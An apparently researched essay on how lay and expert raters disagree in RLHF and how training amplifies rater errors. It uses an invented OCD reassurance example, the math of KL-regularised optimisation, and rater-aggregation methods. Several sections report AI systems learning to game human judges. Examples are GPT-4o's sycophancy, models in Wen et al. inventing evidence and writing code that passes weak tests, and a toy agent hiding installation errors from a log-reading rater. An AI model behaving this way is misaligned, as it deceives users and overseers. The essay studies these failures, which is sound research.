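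The "low accuracy" group included answers that no physician had called wrong, such as an answer that three marked "maybe" and one marked "yes". The physicians who set the labels also seem to have known that the answers came from an AI. Six other physicians who rated the AI's and the doctors' answers blind found no significant difference in accuracy, but physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. So some of the "wrong" answers that lay people accepted may have been reasonable answers that physicians marked down because an AI wrote them. GPT-3 is also very old, and current chatbots make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

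The same table roughly shows how often lay raters reject correct answers. They called 19% of the doctors' answers invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy AI answers. If the doctors were mostly right, lay people rejected correct expert advice more often than correct AI advice. Judging by how the answers read, I doubt the medical content was the main reason. One doctor's reply opens with "2 difficulties with: this question" and then corrects the patient about how pacemakers work. Participants said they understood the doctors' answers less well (3.97 out of 5, compared with about 4.5 for the AI's).

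Lay judgement was better among the AI answers alone, which one system wrote in a single style. Raters rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. With equal numbers of each, about 72% of rejected answers would be low-accuracy. These results fit the idea that lay people notice some real problems when style is held constant, but that differences in style can outweigh those problems in their judgement.

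Lay people may also rate emotional support generously. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) consistently rated messages as more empathic than trained experts did. This is closer to false approval than to false rejection. Their agreement with the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 depending on the aspect of empathy, with a median of 0.33.

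### Preferring the answer experts didn't write

Lay people slightly prefer a chatbot's legal advice to a lawyer's when they don't know the source. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), three lawyers and ChatGPT answered 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. Among 50 people who didn't know the source, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new people gave 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people, who were told the source, showed no clear preference.

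Two of the questions show how ChatGPT's answers could mislead people. In one, a man asks about his father's ticket under a "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeats the name and explains the offence, while the lawyer works out that he probably means the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. In the other, a council has told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence. ChatGPT advises complying, but the lawyer says that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that rules about colour or material apply only in special cases such as conservation areas. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

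No independent lawyer rated the answers, so nobody has shown that the lawyers' advice was better, and this is only an apparent case of false rejection. The lawyers were unpaid and were told to be succinct, and one of them was an author of the study. The preference was also small, and people mostly accepted both kinds of advice, rating each about 7 out of 9.

Lay people and experts disagree most about fiction. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and 131 lay people then compared human and AI excerpts blind, and no writer judged their own work. When the models were given only a prompt and some examples, the experts preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time, compared with 44% for lay judges.

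A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the AI excerpt about 0.24 points above the human one if it were trained on the lay judges' choices, and about 1.56 points below if it were trained on the experts' choices.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report what seems to be the same experiment with a larger lay group of 516 college-educated readers. These readers also leaned slightly towards the AI on writing quality, choosing it 50% to 62% of the time depending on the model, but they hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts).

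Lay judges mostly explained their preferences in terms of flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a piece was easier to follow, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. The lay judges' reasons resemble those of the Harvard physics students who thought they had learned more from a smooth lecture. A test could show that the students were wrong, but preferring one excerpt to another is a matter of taste, so this isn't false rejection of an expert-correct action. It does show that a large expert–lay reversal can happen, and what a reward model would learn from it.

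The experts' preference reversed when the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's excerpts on quality, the experts about 58% of the time and the general readers about 70%. Before that training, the experts had liked an excerpt less the more confidently detection software flagged it as AI-written, partly because of clichés. General readers cared much less about such signs. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and a new comparison might give different results.

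### Where lay people and experts agree

In several medical studies, lay people and professionals reached similar judgments. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of written replies from chatbots and health workers. Raters found the chatbots more empathic in 13 of them, and the pooled difference was large, at 0.87 standard deviations. The two exceptions were both in dermatology.

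Some of these studies used both lay and expert raters. In a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, patients and specialists both rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic than those of an expert panel. In a study by Guo and colleagues that year, patients and surgeons both found ChatGPT more compassionate than surgeons. So at least for the warmth of a written answer, a company would have learned much the same from either group.

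Warmth is an easier target than correctness, though, and the evidence for it isn't strong. None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions themselves, and 14 of the studies used unvalidated scales. Raters can also agree that AI answers are warm even when some of those answers may be unsafe. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, another review, reports that physicians in Armbruster's study rated a small number of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. The review also finds that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers.

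In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three patients and three specialists judged accuracy as well. The study took 263 questions from a Chinese handbook on inflammatory bowel disease, a long-term illness of the gut. The raters compared the handbook's answers, most of them written by doctors, with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

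Across 1,578 choices, the six raters preferred ChatGPT's answers to the handbook's 48.4% of the time, and neither the doctors nor the patients saw a clear difference in overall quality. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete, but the doctors rated the handbook higher on accuracy, while the patients leaned towards ChatGPT.

You would expect that split on accuracy if patients mistake completeness for correctness. But the evidence is weak, because each group had only three people and the doctors' result (P = 0.02) is not impressive in a study that ran so many tests. The researchers set aside a similar result on empathy (P = 0.03) for that reason. All six raters agreed on the better answer for only 29 of the 263 questions. Six people choosing at random would agree on about eight, so the raters shared some judgement, but not much. The ChatGPT answers date from September 2023.

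### Disagreement in ordinary rating data

The studies so far used questions that researchers had picked, but developers train on much more varied comparisons. MultiPref, a public collection of such comparisons, shows how lay and expert ratings differ. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons between two AI answers. Two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) rated each comparison.

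*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers' verdicts on AI answers with experts' verdicts. The cleanest comparison uses the 2,885 cases in which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of these cases. They gave different verdicts in 23.6%, which also counts cases where only one group called a tie.

When lay raters and experts each agree among themselves, the two groups pick opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. Jha treats this as a minimum because it excludes comparisons that divided either group. With those included, the groups pick opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on how you break ties within a group.

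It would be a mistake to read the 9.2% as the rate at which lay people get things wrong. The two experts on a comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so having a degree in the subject clearly doesn't settle which answer is better. Jha also looked at a second collection, MT-Bench, in which both groups were fairly expert: the people who built the benchmark, and experts they had recruited. Those groups picked opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. The collections differ, so this is a rough comparison, but two groups of experts contradicted each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did. (MT-Bench includes coding questions, but Jha doesn't report them separately, so this says little about code in particular.)

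Much of the disagreement seems to be about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read samples of comparisons that had divided raters, including 50 from MultiPref, and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per comparison. In the MultiPref sample, the length of the answers played a part in 38%, and formatting and unclear requests in 20% each. Factual errors and similar faults played a part in only 14%, but this figure may be too low because the people doing the sorting were AI researchers, who could easily miss a medical or legal error that only a specialist would notice.

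Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human raters' scores matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI raters' scores about 64%. It's hard to say whether 70% is bad without knowing how often two experts would match each other. If they matched only half the time, as in MultiPref, 70% would look rather good.

AI judges don't always agree with experts more than lay raters do. Jha tested three AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. But in Chi's study, the AI judges agreed fairly well with the average of the two experts on endorsing (kappas of 0.63 and 0.65), and better than the lay raters did (0.41). The results possibly differ because Chi's judges had a detailed checklist, while Jha's gave an overall preference.

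Developers could easily overlook these disagreements because they largely disappear in averages. When Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by the experts' ratings and then by the crowdworkers', the order was identical. That was partly luck, since Jha estimates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank. And a reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking doesn't show that its training data is sound.

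If MultiPref contains any expert-correct answers that look wrong to lay raters, many of them should be among the 9.2% of cases (only about 265 comparisons) in which two agreeing experts contradict two agreeing crowdworkers. Specialists could read them all in a few days and separate differences of taste from cases where the crowdworkers lacked a fact.

### The missing test

None of these studies measures how lay people and specialists rate an action backed by good outcome evidence, such as declining to reassure someone with OCD for the fifth time. The fiction study found the expected pattern of ratings, but it concerns taste. In the legal study, lay people preferred the non-expert answer, but nobody checked which answer was right. Lay people called 19% of doctors' answers invalid, probably as much because of bad writing as anything else. So the claim that lay raters mark down expert-correct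 AI answers rests mainly on inference from cases outside AI, such as the one-star ratings that patients give doctors who don't prescribe antibiotics.

Lay people might not always get the OCD case wrong. Some of the Reddit posts that Barkhuff collected warned other users to stop asking ChatGPT for reassurance. As far as we know, the people who wrote them have no clinical training, but they have experience of the disorder, which most raters lack.

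Researchers could test this directly, at little expense, by showing lay raters and OCD clinicians the same two replies to the door-handle question, one supportive and one reassuring, under two descriptions of the user. In the first, the user has OCD and has already asked four times that day. In the second, the user doesn't have OCD and is asking for the first time. Someone who understands the case should choose the supportive reply under the first description and the reassuring reply under the second. Someone who always chooses the reassuring reply makes a false rejection only under the first description, and someone who has merely learned that reassurance is bad gets the second one wrong.

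About 50 raters for each description would usually be enough to tell a 70–30 split from an even one. For this question, that would show whether raters mark down the correct reply or can't tell the difference. Researchers would need dozens of such pairs, from several fields, to say how common the problem is.

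## What does training do with an action that raters misjudge?

Suppose a developer asks raters to compare the supportive and reassuring replies to the fifth door-handle question. Lay raters make 80% of the comparisons and pick the supportive reply 25% of the time. OCD specialists make the other 20% and pick it 90% of the time. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

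The supportive reply wins 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 90% = 38% of the comparisons. The developer fits the reward model to that total, which could also have come from a single group of raters who each pick the supportive reply 38% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit puts the supportive reply's score about 0.49 below the other reply's, because ln(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.49.

At this point the specialists' view still has some influence on the scores, since the supportive reply is only half a point behind. The bigger change comes when the developer trains the policy on those scores.

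### How a small gap becomes a large one

Developers usually train the policy to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

The **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. Suppose the policy can give only these two replies. The starting model gives the supportive one with probability q, and the trained policy gives it with probability p. The divergence is then

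p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p equals q and rises faster and faster as they separate. Moving probability to the reassuring reply raises the average score at a constant rate, so at some point the next bit of movement costs more than it earns. To find that point, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + gap/β

Or, in terms of odds:

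new odds = old odds × exp(gap/β)

With a gap of −0.49, the probability of the supportive reply after training is:

| β | If it started at 50% | If it started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 6% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, training with β = 1 leads it to give them in the same 38–62 split as the raters' choices. With β = 0.1, it almost never gives the supportive reply, even though raters chose that reply in 38% of comparisons.

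A higher β would preserve the supportive reply, along with every bad habit of the starting model that raters rightly marked down. The β values in the table don't carry over to other systems, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

As with any systematic error, more comparisons from the same mix of raters don't help. They only pin down the 38% more precisely.

Changing the mix does help. If specialists make a share s of the comparisons, the supportive reply wins 0.25(1 − s) + 0.9s of them, which reaches one half when s is about 38.5%. To make training neutral, the developer would therefore need nearly twice as many specialist comparisons, or could count each existing one two and a half times. Above that share, the exaggeration favours the supportive reply. If specialists made 47% of comparisons, the supportive reply would win about 55%, and with β at 0.1 the policy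 would go from giving it half the time to 90% of the time.

The odds formula also holds for any pair of replies when the policy can produce many. But it describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. The reward model also has to generalise from other conversations. If few of its training examples involve someone asking the same question five times, it may score the supportive reply by what raters like in ordinary conversations, where a direct answer is usually better.

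*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a perfect optimum. **Sycophancy** is an AI system's tendency to say what pleases or agrees with the user rather than what is accurate or useful. The paper traces it to the raters' preferences rather than to errors in fitting the reward model. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, whether training increases or reduces sycophancy depends mainly on whether the starting model's replies that endorse the user's view score higher on average than its other replies. The experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* confirmed the direction of the effect. The paper also proposes a correction to the scores, which it supports with a proof but does not test experimentally.

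### Looking good and being good

The two-reply example leaves out a third option, which is to take the correct action and spend some effort making it look correct. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater guesses at the rest and scores what the rater believes happened. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy.

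Here are three replies to the door-handle question, again with invented values. The third offers the same help as the supportive reply, but only after six paragraphs explaining to a frightened person why reassurance is bad for them.

| Reply | True value | Value the rater estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 10 | 4 |
| Reassuring | 2 | 7 |
| Supportive, with a long defence | 8 | 8 |

If the policy can give only the first two replies, training moves it towards the reassuring one. Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**, which means that raters overestimate the trained policy more than they overestimate the best policy, so the trained policy looks better to them. The definition doesn't require the system to intend anything.

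If all three replies are available, training moves the policy to the long defence. This is **overjustification**, in which the rater underestimates the system less than before but the true value falls. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour-long meeting with an adviser going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem says that if RLHF settles on a policy that looks best but isn't best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that RLHF would have passed over. It follows from a simple identity:

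apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Compared with the best policy, the trained one has a higher apparent value and a lower true value. The difference between the two must therefore have grown, which means that the overestimate rose or the underestimate fell. (Switching from the supportive to the reassuring reply does both, so it formally counts as overjustification too, although nobody would normally use the word that way.)

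For expert-correct actions, overjustification is probably the better of the two outcomes, because the patient still gets most of the benefit. In the invented example, it loses 2 points, while switching to reassurance loses 8. But a system will learn it only if the defence persuades raters. If raters valued the long defence at 6 instead of 8, training would go back to favouring reassurance.

More suspicious raters don't solve the problem either. Lang and colleagues describe an AI system that installs two software packages while a person judges it by a log file. In one version, if the log doesn't mention the second package, the system could have skipped it, or the installation could have failed and the system hid the error message. If the rater is too trusting, the system learns to hide errors. In another version, a successful installation also leaves no message. If the rater is too suspicious,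 the system learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. In simulations with an artificial rater, the system switched behavior almost exactly where predicted.

The theorem concerns things the rater can't see, such as how the patient is doing three months later. It doesn't cover a rater who knows what will happen to the patient but values it differently from the clinician.

### Correcting for what raters believe

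Developers might still learn from a mistaken rating if they knew what the rater believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for being there. A developer who knew what the raters thought they saw could reward grasping instead.

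The same idea works for the door-handle replies in the table above. Suppose the rater cares about relief today and recovery later, and the developer doesn't know how much weight each gets. The rater believes that the reassuring reply gives 3 units of relief and 2 of recovery, and that the supportive one gives no relief and 2 of recovery. The rater's scores of 7 and 4 then give two equations:

3 × relief weight + 2 × recovery weight = 7

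2 × recovery weight = 4

So recovery has a weight of 2 and relief a weight of 1. Suppose clinical evidence shows that the reassuring reply really gives 3 units of relief but sets recovery back by 0.5, while the supportive one gives no relief and 5 units of recovery. With the rater's weights unchanged, the reassuring reply is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the supportive one 10, so the ranking reverses.

This takes the values from the rater and the facts from the evidence, much as Coyne recommends. But the developer has to know both what the rater believed and what really happens, and a developer who already has good clinical evidence has solved much of the problem.

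Sometimes even that isn't enough. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater scores four pieces of code, one of which contains a security hole that the rater misses. Since the rater never knowingly scores a security hole, the ratings fit a rater who hates security holes and one who loves them equally well. Adding one piece of code with a hole that the rater notices shows which is true. The equivalent for OCD would be a case in which the rater can see that reassurance is making someone worse.

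There is little evidence that this works in practice. Lang and colleagues tried a version of it in four simulated settings, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Their method found the best policy in three settings and ordinary RLHF found it in none, but they attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also prove that small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided that the ratings would determine what the rater values if those beliefs were known exactly. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent what raters believe, but they haven't tested this.

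Developers may also wrongly dismiss a rating as a mistake. If a rater objects to a triage plan on moral grounds and the developer assumes a factual error, correcting the rating will turn the objection into support for the plan.

Raters' beliefs about the AI system's abilities also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If raters overestimate how well the car drives and reward it for taking that road, it may later drive off the cliff.

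To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips showing two legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (P = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed clearly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants and used only answers they were extremely confident about.

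In a separate simulation, raters who correctly judged how often the system made random moves usually produced the best-performing policy. But when the system moved at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never did produced a better policy than raters who knew the true rate.

A rater may be right to reject an expert's action when an AI system would carry it out. Leaving a stabbed man's blood pressure low is sensible if a surgeon is minutes away, but a rater could reasonably mark down that advice from a chatbot that hasn't asked how far away the hospital is.

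### When the right action looks dishonest

Raters can also discourage a correct action without making any mistake. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows this with a model of a car mechanic who serves one customer after another.

Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gains the customer u and the wrong one loses them w, which is larger than u. A customer who stays away gets zero. An honest mechanic wants exactly what the customer wants. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic did in the past but not whether the cars needed them.

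Suppose u is 1, w is 2, and customers start out 99% sure that the mechanic is honest. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, the chance that the mechanic is bad is about 56%. After eight it is 72%, and customers stop hiring the mechanic, since hiring is worthwhile only when that chance is below 67%.

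Suppose an honest mechanic has just replaced seven engines, all of which needed it, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it would end the business, while a tune-up would prove that the mechanic is honest, because a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. So the mechanic does a tune-up, which is bad for the customer. Customers can work this out, so they stay away after seven engines. The mechanic then has the same reason to avoid replacing a seventh engine, then a sixth, and so on back to the first, so nobody hires the mechanic even when everyone believes the mechanic is 99% likely to be honest.

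This version assumes that customers always return to a mechanic who has proved honest. Under that assumption, for hiring to collapse, the mechanic must value the next customer at more than (u + w)/(2u + w) times the present one, which is 75% here (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation in Markets*). Without that assumption, some hiring can survive, but the honest mechanic's average gain still shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

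*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) extends the result to other experts, including doctors and stockbrokers. The result requires that customers can walk away and that anything good enough to attract them might also be taken as a sign of a bad expert. Letting customers see how the repairs turned out doesn't prevent the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) finds that the harm goes away if customers remember only a few recent repairs, but only because they then learn too little to change their decisions.

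The market can survive if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to do the right repair regardless of how it affects his business. A developer could try to act like such a mechanic by deciding in advance how its system should respond to repeated reassurance-seeking, and not letting ratings change that decision.

People are less calculating than the mechanic in the model. An experiment that followed the model closely found no significant effect of reputation. Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues (2019) ran a simpler one in *Doing Bad to Look Good*, where a major repair always paid the seller more, although buyers usually needed only a minor one. When a major repair was needed and the buyer could later share money with the seller, sellers chose the minor repair 34% of the time, which left both worse off in that round. When buyers knew who the seller was but couldn't reward them, sellers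 did so 4% of the time.

Training on ratings can put an AI system in the mechanic's position even if the system doesn't reason about its reputation. Because evasive chatbots also decline to answer questions, a rater who knows all about OCD could still suspect that a particular reply is evasive rather than supportive, and mark it down. The mechanic model fits less well when the rater can read the whole conversation, including the four earlier questions, and better when the reason for an action is in a test result or medical record that the rater can't open.

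### What happened to trained systems

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how RLHF affects raters' judgement. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long texts and another to write short programs. They trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from chatbot users' preferences. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

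| Training | Wrong outputs that people approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more correct, if at all. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed the few simple tests people wrote for them. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people much less.

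Other researchers who later re-ran the code found serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500, so the part the model received usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't get the text at all, so it could score only how convincing an answer sounded.

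They fixed these problems in the version with the general reward model and switched to a newer model that could read longer texts. Scores and accuracy then rose together. When they put the cuts back, accuracy dropped sharply, but the original pattern of rising scores and falling accuracy didn't return. They didn't repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems.

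The original team replied that such cuts are common, and that they had deliberately withheld the text from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but the paper mentions neither choice and presents its setup as standard RLHF. The question-answering results are therefore decent evidence of what happens when nobody in the training process can check the answer, but weak evidence about ordinary training. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

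Wen and colleagues' experiment is about false approval. Their main results give the share of wrong outputs that people approved, but not the share of correct outputs that they rejected. Their models also weren't producing correct answers that look wrong to an untrained reader. To study how training affects such answers, researchers could start with a model that often gives the supportive reply, train it on lay ratings, and count how often it still gives that reply.

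One example is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may have been only part of the cause.

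Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. Although these testers were experts in how the model should behave, not clinicians, their objection was outweighed much as the specialists' votes are in the invented example.

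This is mainly false approval as well, since users liked replies that were bad for them. Arguably, they also rejected something better by choosing the new model over the old one, which OpenAI soon brought back. But OpenAI hasn't published the ratings of individual replies, so nobody outside the company can tell whether users gave a thumbs-down to replies that a clinician would have defended.

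## Would expert raters and expert-written criteria solve the problem?

In the invented door-handle example, OCD specialists made 20% of the comparisons and lay raters outvoted them. If only specialists rated such questions, the supportive reply would win 90% of comparisons instead of 38%, and training would favour it.

### Sending each question to a qualified rater

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early account of why using expert raters is difficult. RLHF usually treats all ratings as if they came from one person, but some raters are better than others, and the same rater can judge some outputs well and others poorly. The **expertise problem** is choosing the right rater for each comparison without knowing in advance who is good at what.

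They add a skill term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(−skill × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the true values of the two outputs, and skill depends on both the rater and the comparison. If A is two points better than B, a rater with a skill of 1 picks A 88% of the time, a rater with a skill of 0.1 picks it 55% of the time, and a rater with no skill chooses at random.

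Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested whether choosing more skilled raters helps on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial raters were each skilled at judging a different part of the task. Compared with choosing raters at random, always choosing the most skilled one raised the average score from 396 to 756 for the pole and from 259 to 890 for walking. With only five runs of each, the improvement in walking is clear, but the pole scores varied so much that the difference there could be due to chance.

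The program in this experiment was given each rater's exact skill. A developer working with real people would have to estimate it, as acknowledged in the paper. Skill was never negative, so the worst raters chose at random. The lay raters in the door-handle example are worse than random, since they pick the supportive reply only 25% of the time. A developer who assumed that unskilled raters only add noise would wrongly expect their mistakes to cancel out.

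Someone also has to notice which kind of expert a question needs. A system that sorts questions by topic might send the door-handle question to a specialist in infectious diseases, who would correctly say that HIV doesn't spread that way and pick the reassuring reply.

### Working out who is reliable

One way to estimate skill is to test raters on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, people classified medical images through an app. A simple vote was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting the best performers and weighting their votes by their accuracy in training added three or four percentage points.

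Often there are no known answers. The **Dawid–Skene model**, which two statisticians published in 1979, tries to work out the right answers and the raters' accuracy at the same time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current estimate of each rater's accuracy to weight the votes, and calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
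2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's accuracy.

The procedure can start from the majority vote and repeats its steps until the estimates stabilize. The full model has a table of errors for each rater, so it can correct for one who says "yes" too readily. For pairs of replies shown in random order, one accuracy figure per rater is enough.

This works well if a few experts are scattered among people who click at random, because the experts agree with one another, while the random clickers agree with others only by chance. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) reports that the model can find the experts in that situation, but a simple majority vote does poorly.

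But the model estimates a rater's accuracy only from their agreement with other raters. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If most raters make the same mistake, the model will treat it as a sign of skill.

Suppose three lay raters and two OCD specialists judge 100 pairs of replies. Eighty pairs are ordinary, and each rater gets eight of them wrong, with no two raters wrong about the same pair. In the other 20, which resemble the door-handle case, all the lay raters pick the reassuring reply and both specialists correctly pick the supportive one. The model starts from the majority vote, which is right about the 80 ordinary pairs and wrong about the other 20.

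| Rater | True accuracy | Accuracy the model first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Each lay rater | 72% | 92% |
| Each specialist | 92% | 72% |

The model's accuracy estimates for the specialists and the lay raters are exactly reversed. Weighting the votes by these estimates gives odds of about 230 to 1 that the reassuring reply is better, although the vote was only three to two. Further rounds don't correct this. Even if the developer started the procedure from the specialists' answers, it would switch to the lay raters' answers by the fourth round, because those answers imply fewer errors overall.

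Testing the raters first would help only if the test included cases like the door-handle one, because all five raters score 90% on the ordinary pairs.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates* found a similar failure when there were two types of question and some raters were expert in only one of them. The model treated those raters as reliable on both types. AI raters can cause the same problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper bound on how often two AI models agree on a false claim, but warns that the real rate can exceed it.

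### Finding a minority that is right

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a method that can select an answer even when only a minority chose it. Each person answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The **surprisingly popular** rule picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (Harrisburg is), but most people say yes. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives some illustrative numbers:

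| Answer | Share of people | Share of "yes" answers they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (wrong) | 60% | 90% |
| No (right) | 40% | 60% |

The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% "yes". Only 60% say yes, so that answer is less popular than expected. "No" gets 40%, more than the predicted 22%, so the rule picks it.

The rule works here because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, while people who have never heard of it assume nearly everyone agrees with them. Asking people how confident they were wouldn't have helped, because both groups were about equally confident.

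Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The rule also did better than the alternatives when dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant.

The results for predicting future events are weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students to predict American football games. The rule was right 51.4% of the time and a majority vote 53.9%. Among the students who had scored best on a football quiz, the rule did slightly better than the majority (60.2% against 59.0%). But when they asked people to predict US election results, the rule did worse than the majority among those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable (71.8% against 77.3%). These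 differences are small, but they suggest choosing raters by testing them rather than by asking how much they know.

Suppose 100 raters compare the door-handle replies. Thirty know about OCD, pick the supportive reply and expect 20% of raters to do the same. The other 70 pick the reassuring reply and expect 10% of raters to pick the supportive one. The supportive reply wins because 30% of raters pick it, more than the 13% they predicted on average.

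But experts sometimes forget how little other people know. If those 30 raters expected 80% to agree with them, the average prediction would be 31%, and the supportive reply would narrowly lose.

The rule can also favour a mistaken minority. Suppose 10% of raters prefer a curt refusal to the supportive reply because they have heard that therapists should ignore requests for reassurance. They know their view is unusual and expect only 10% of raters to share it, while everyone else expects 2%. The refusal is then surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule picks the best answer given the available evidence, but only if people reason as their model assumes, and they acknowledge that real people won't quite do so.

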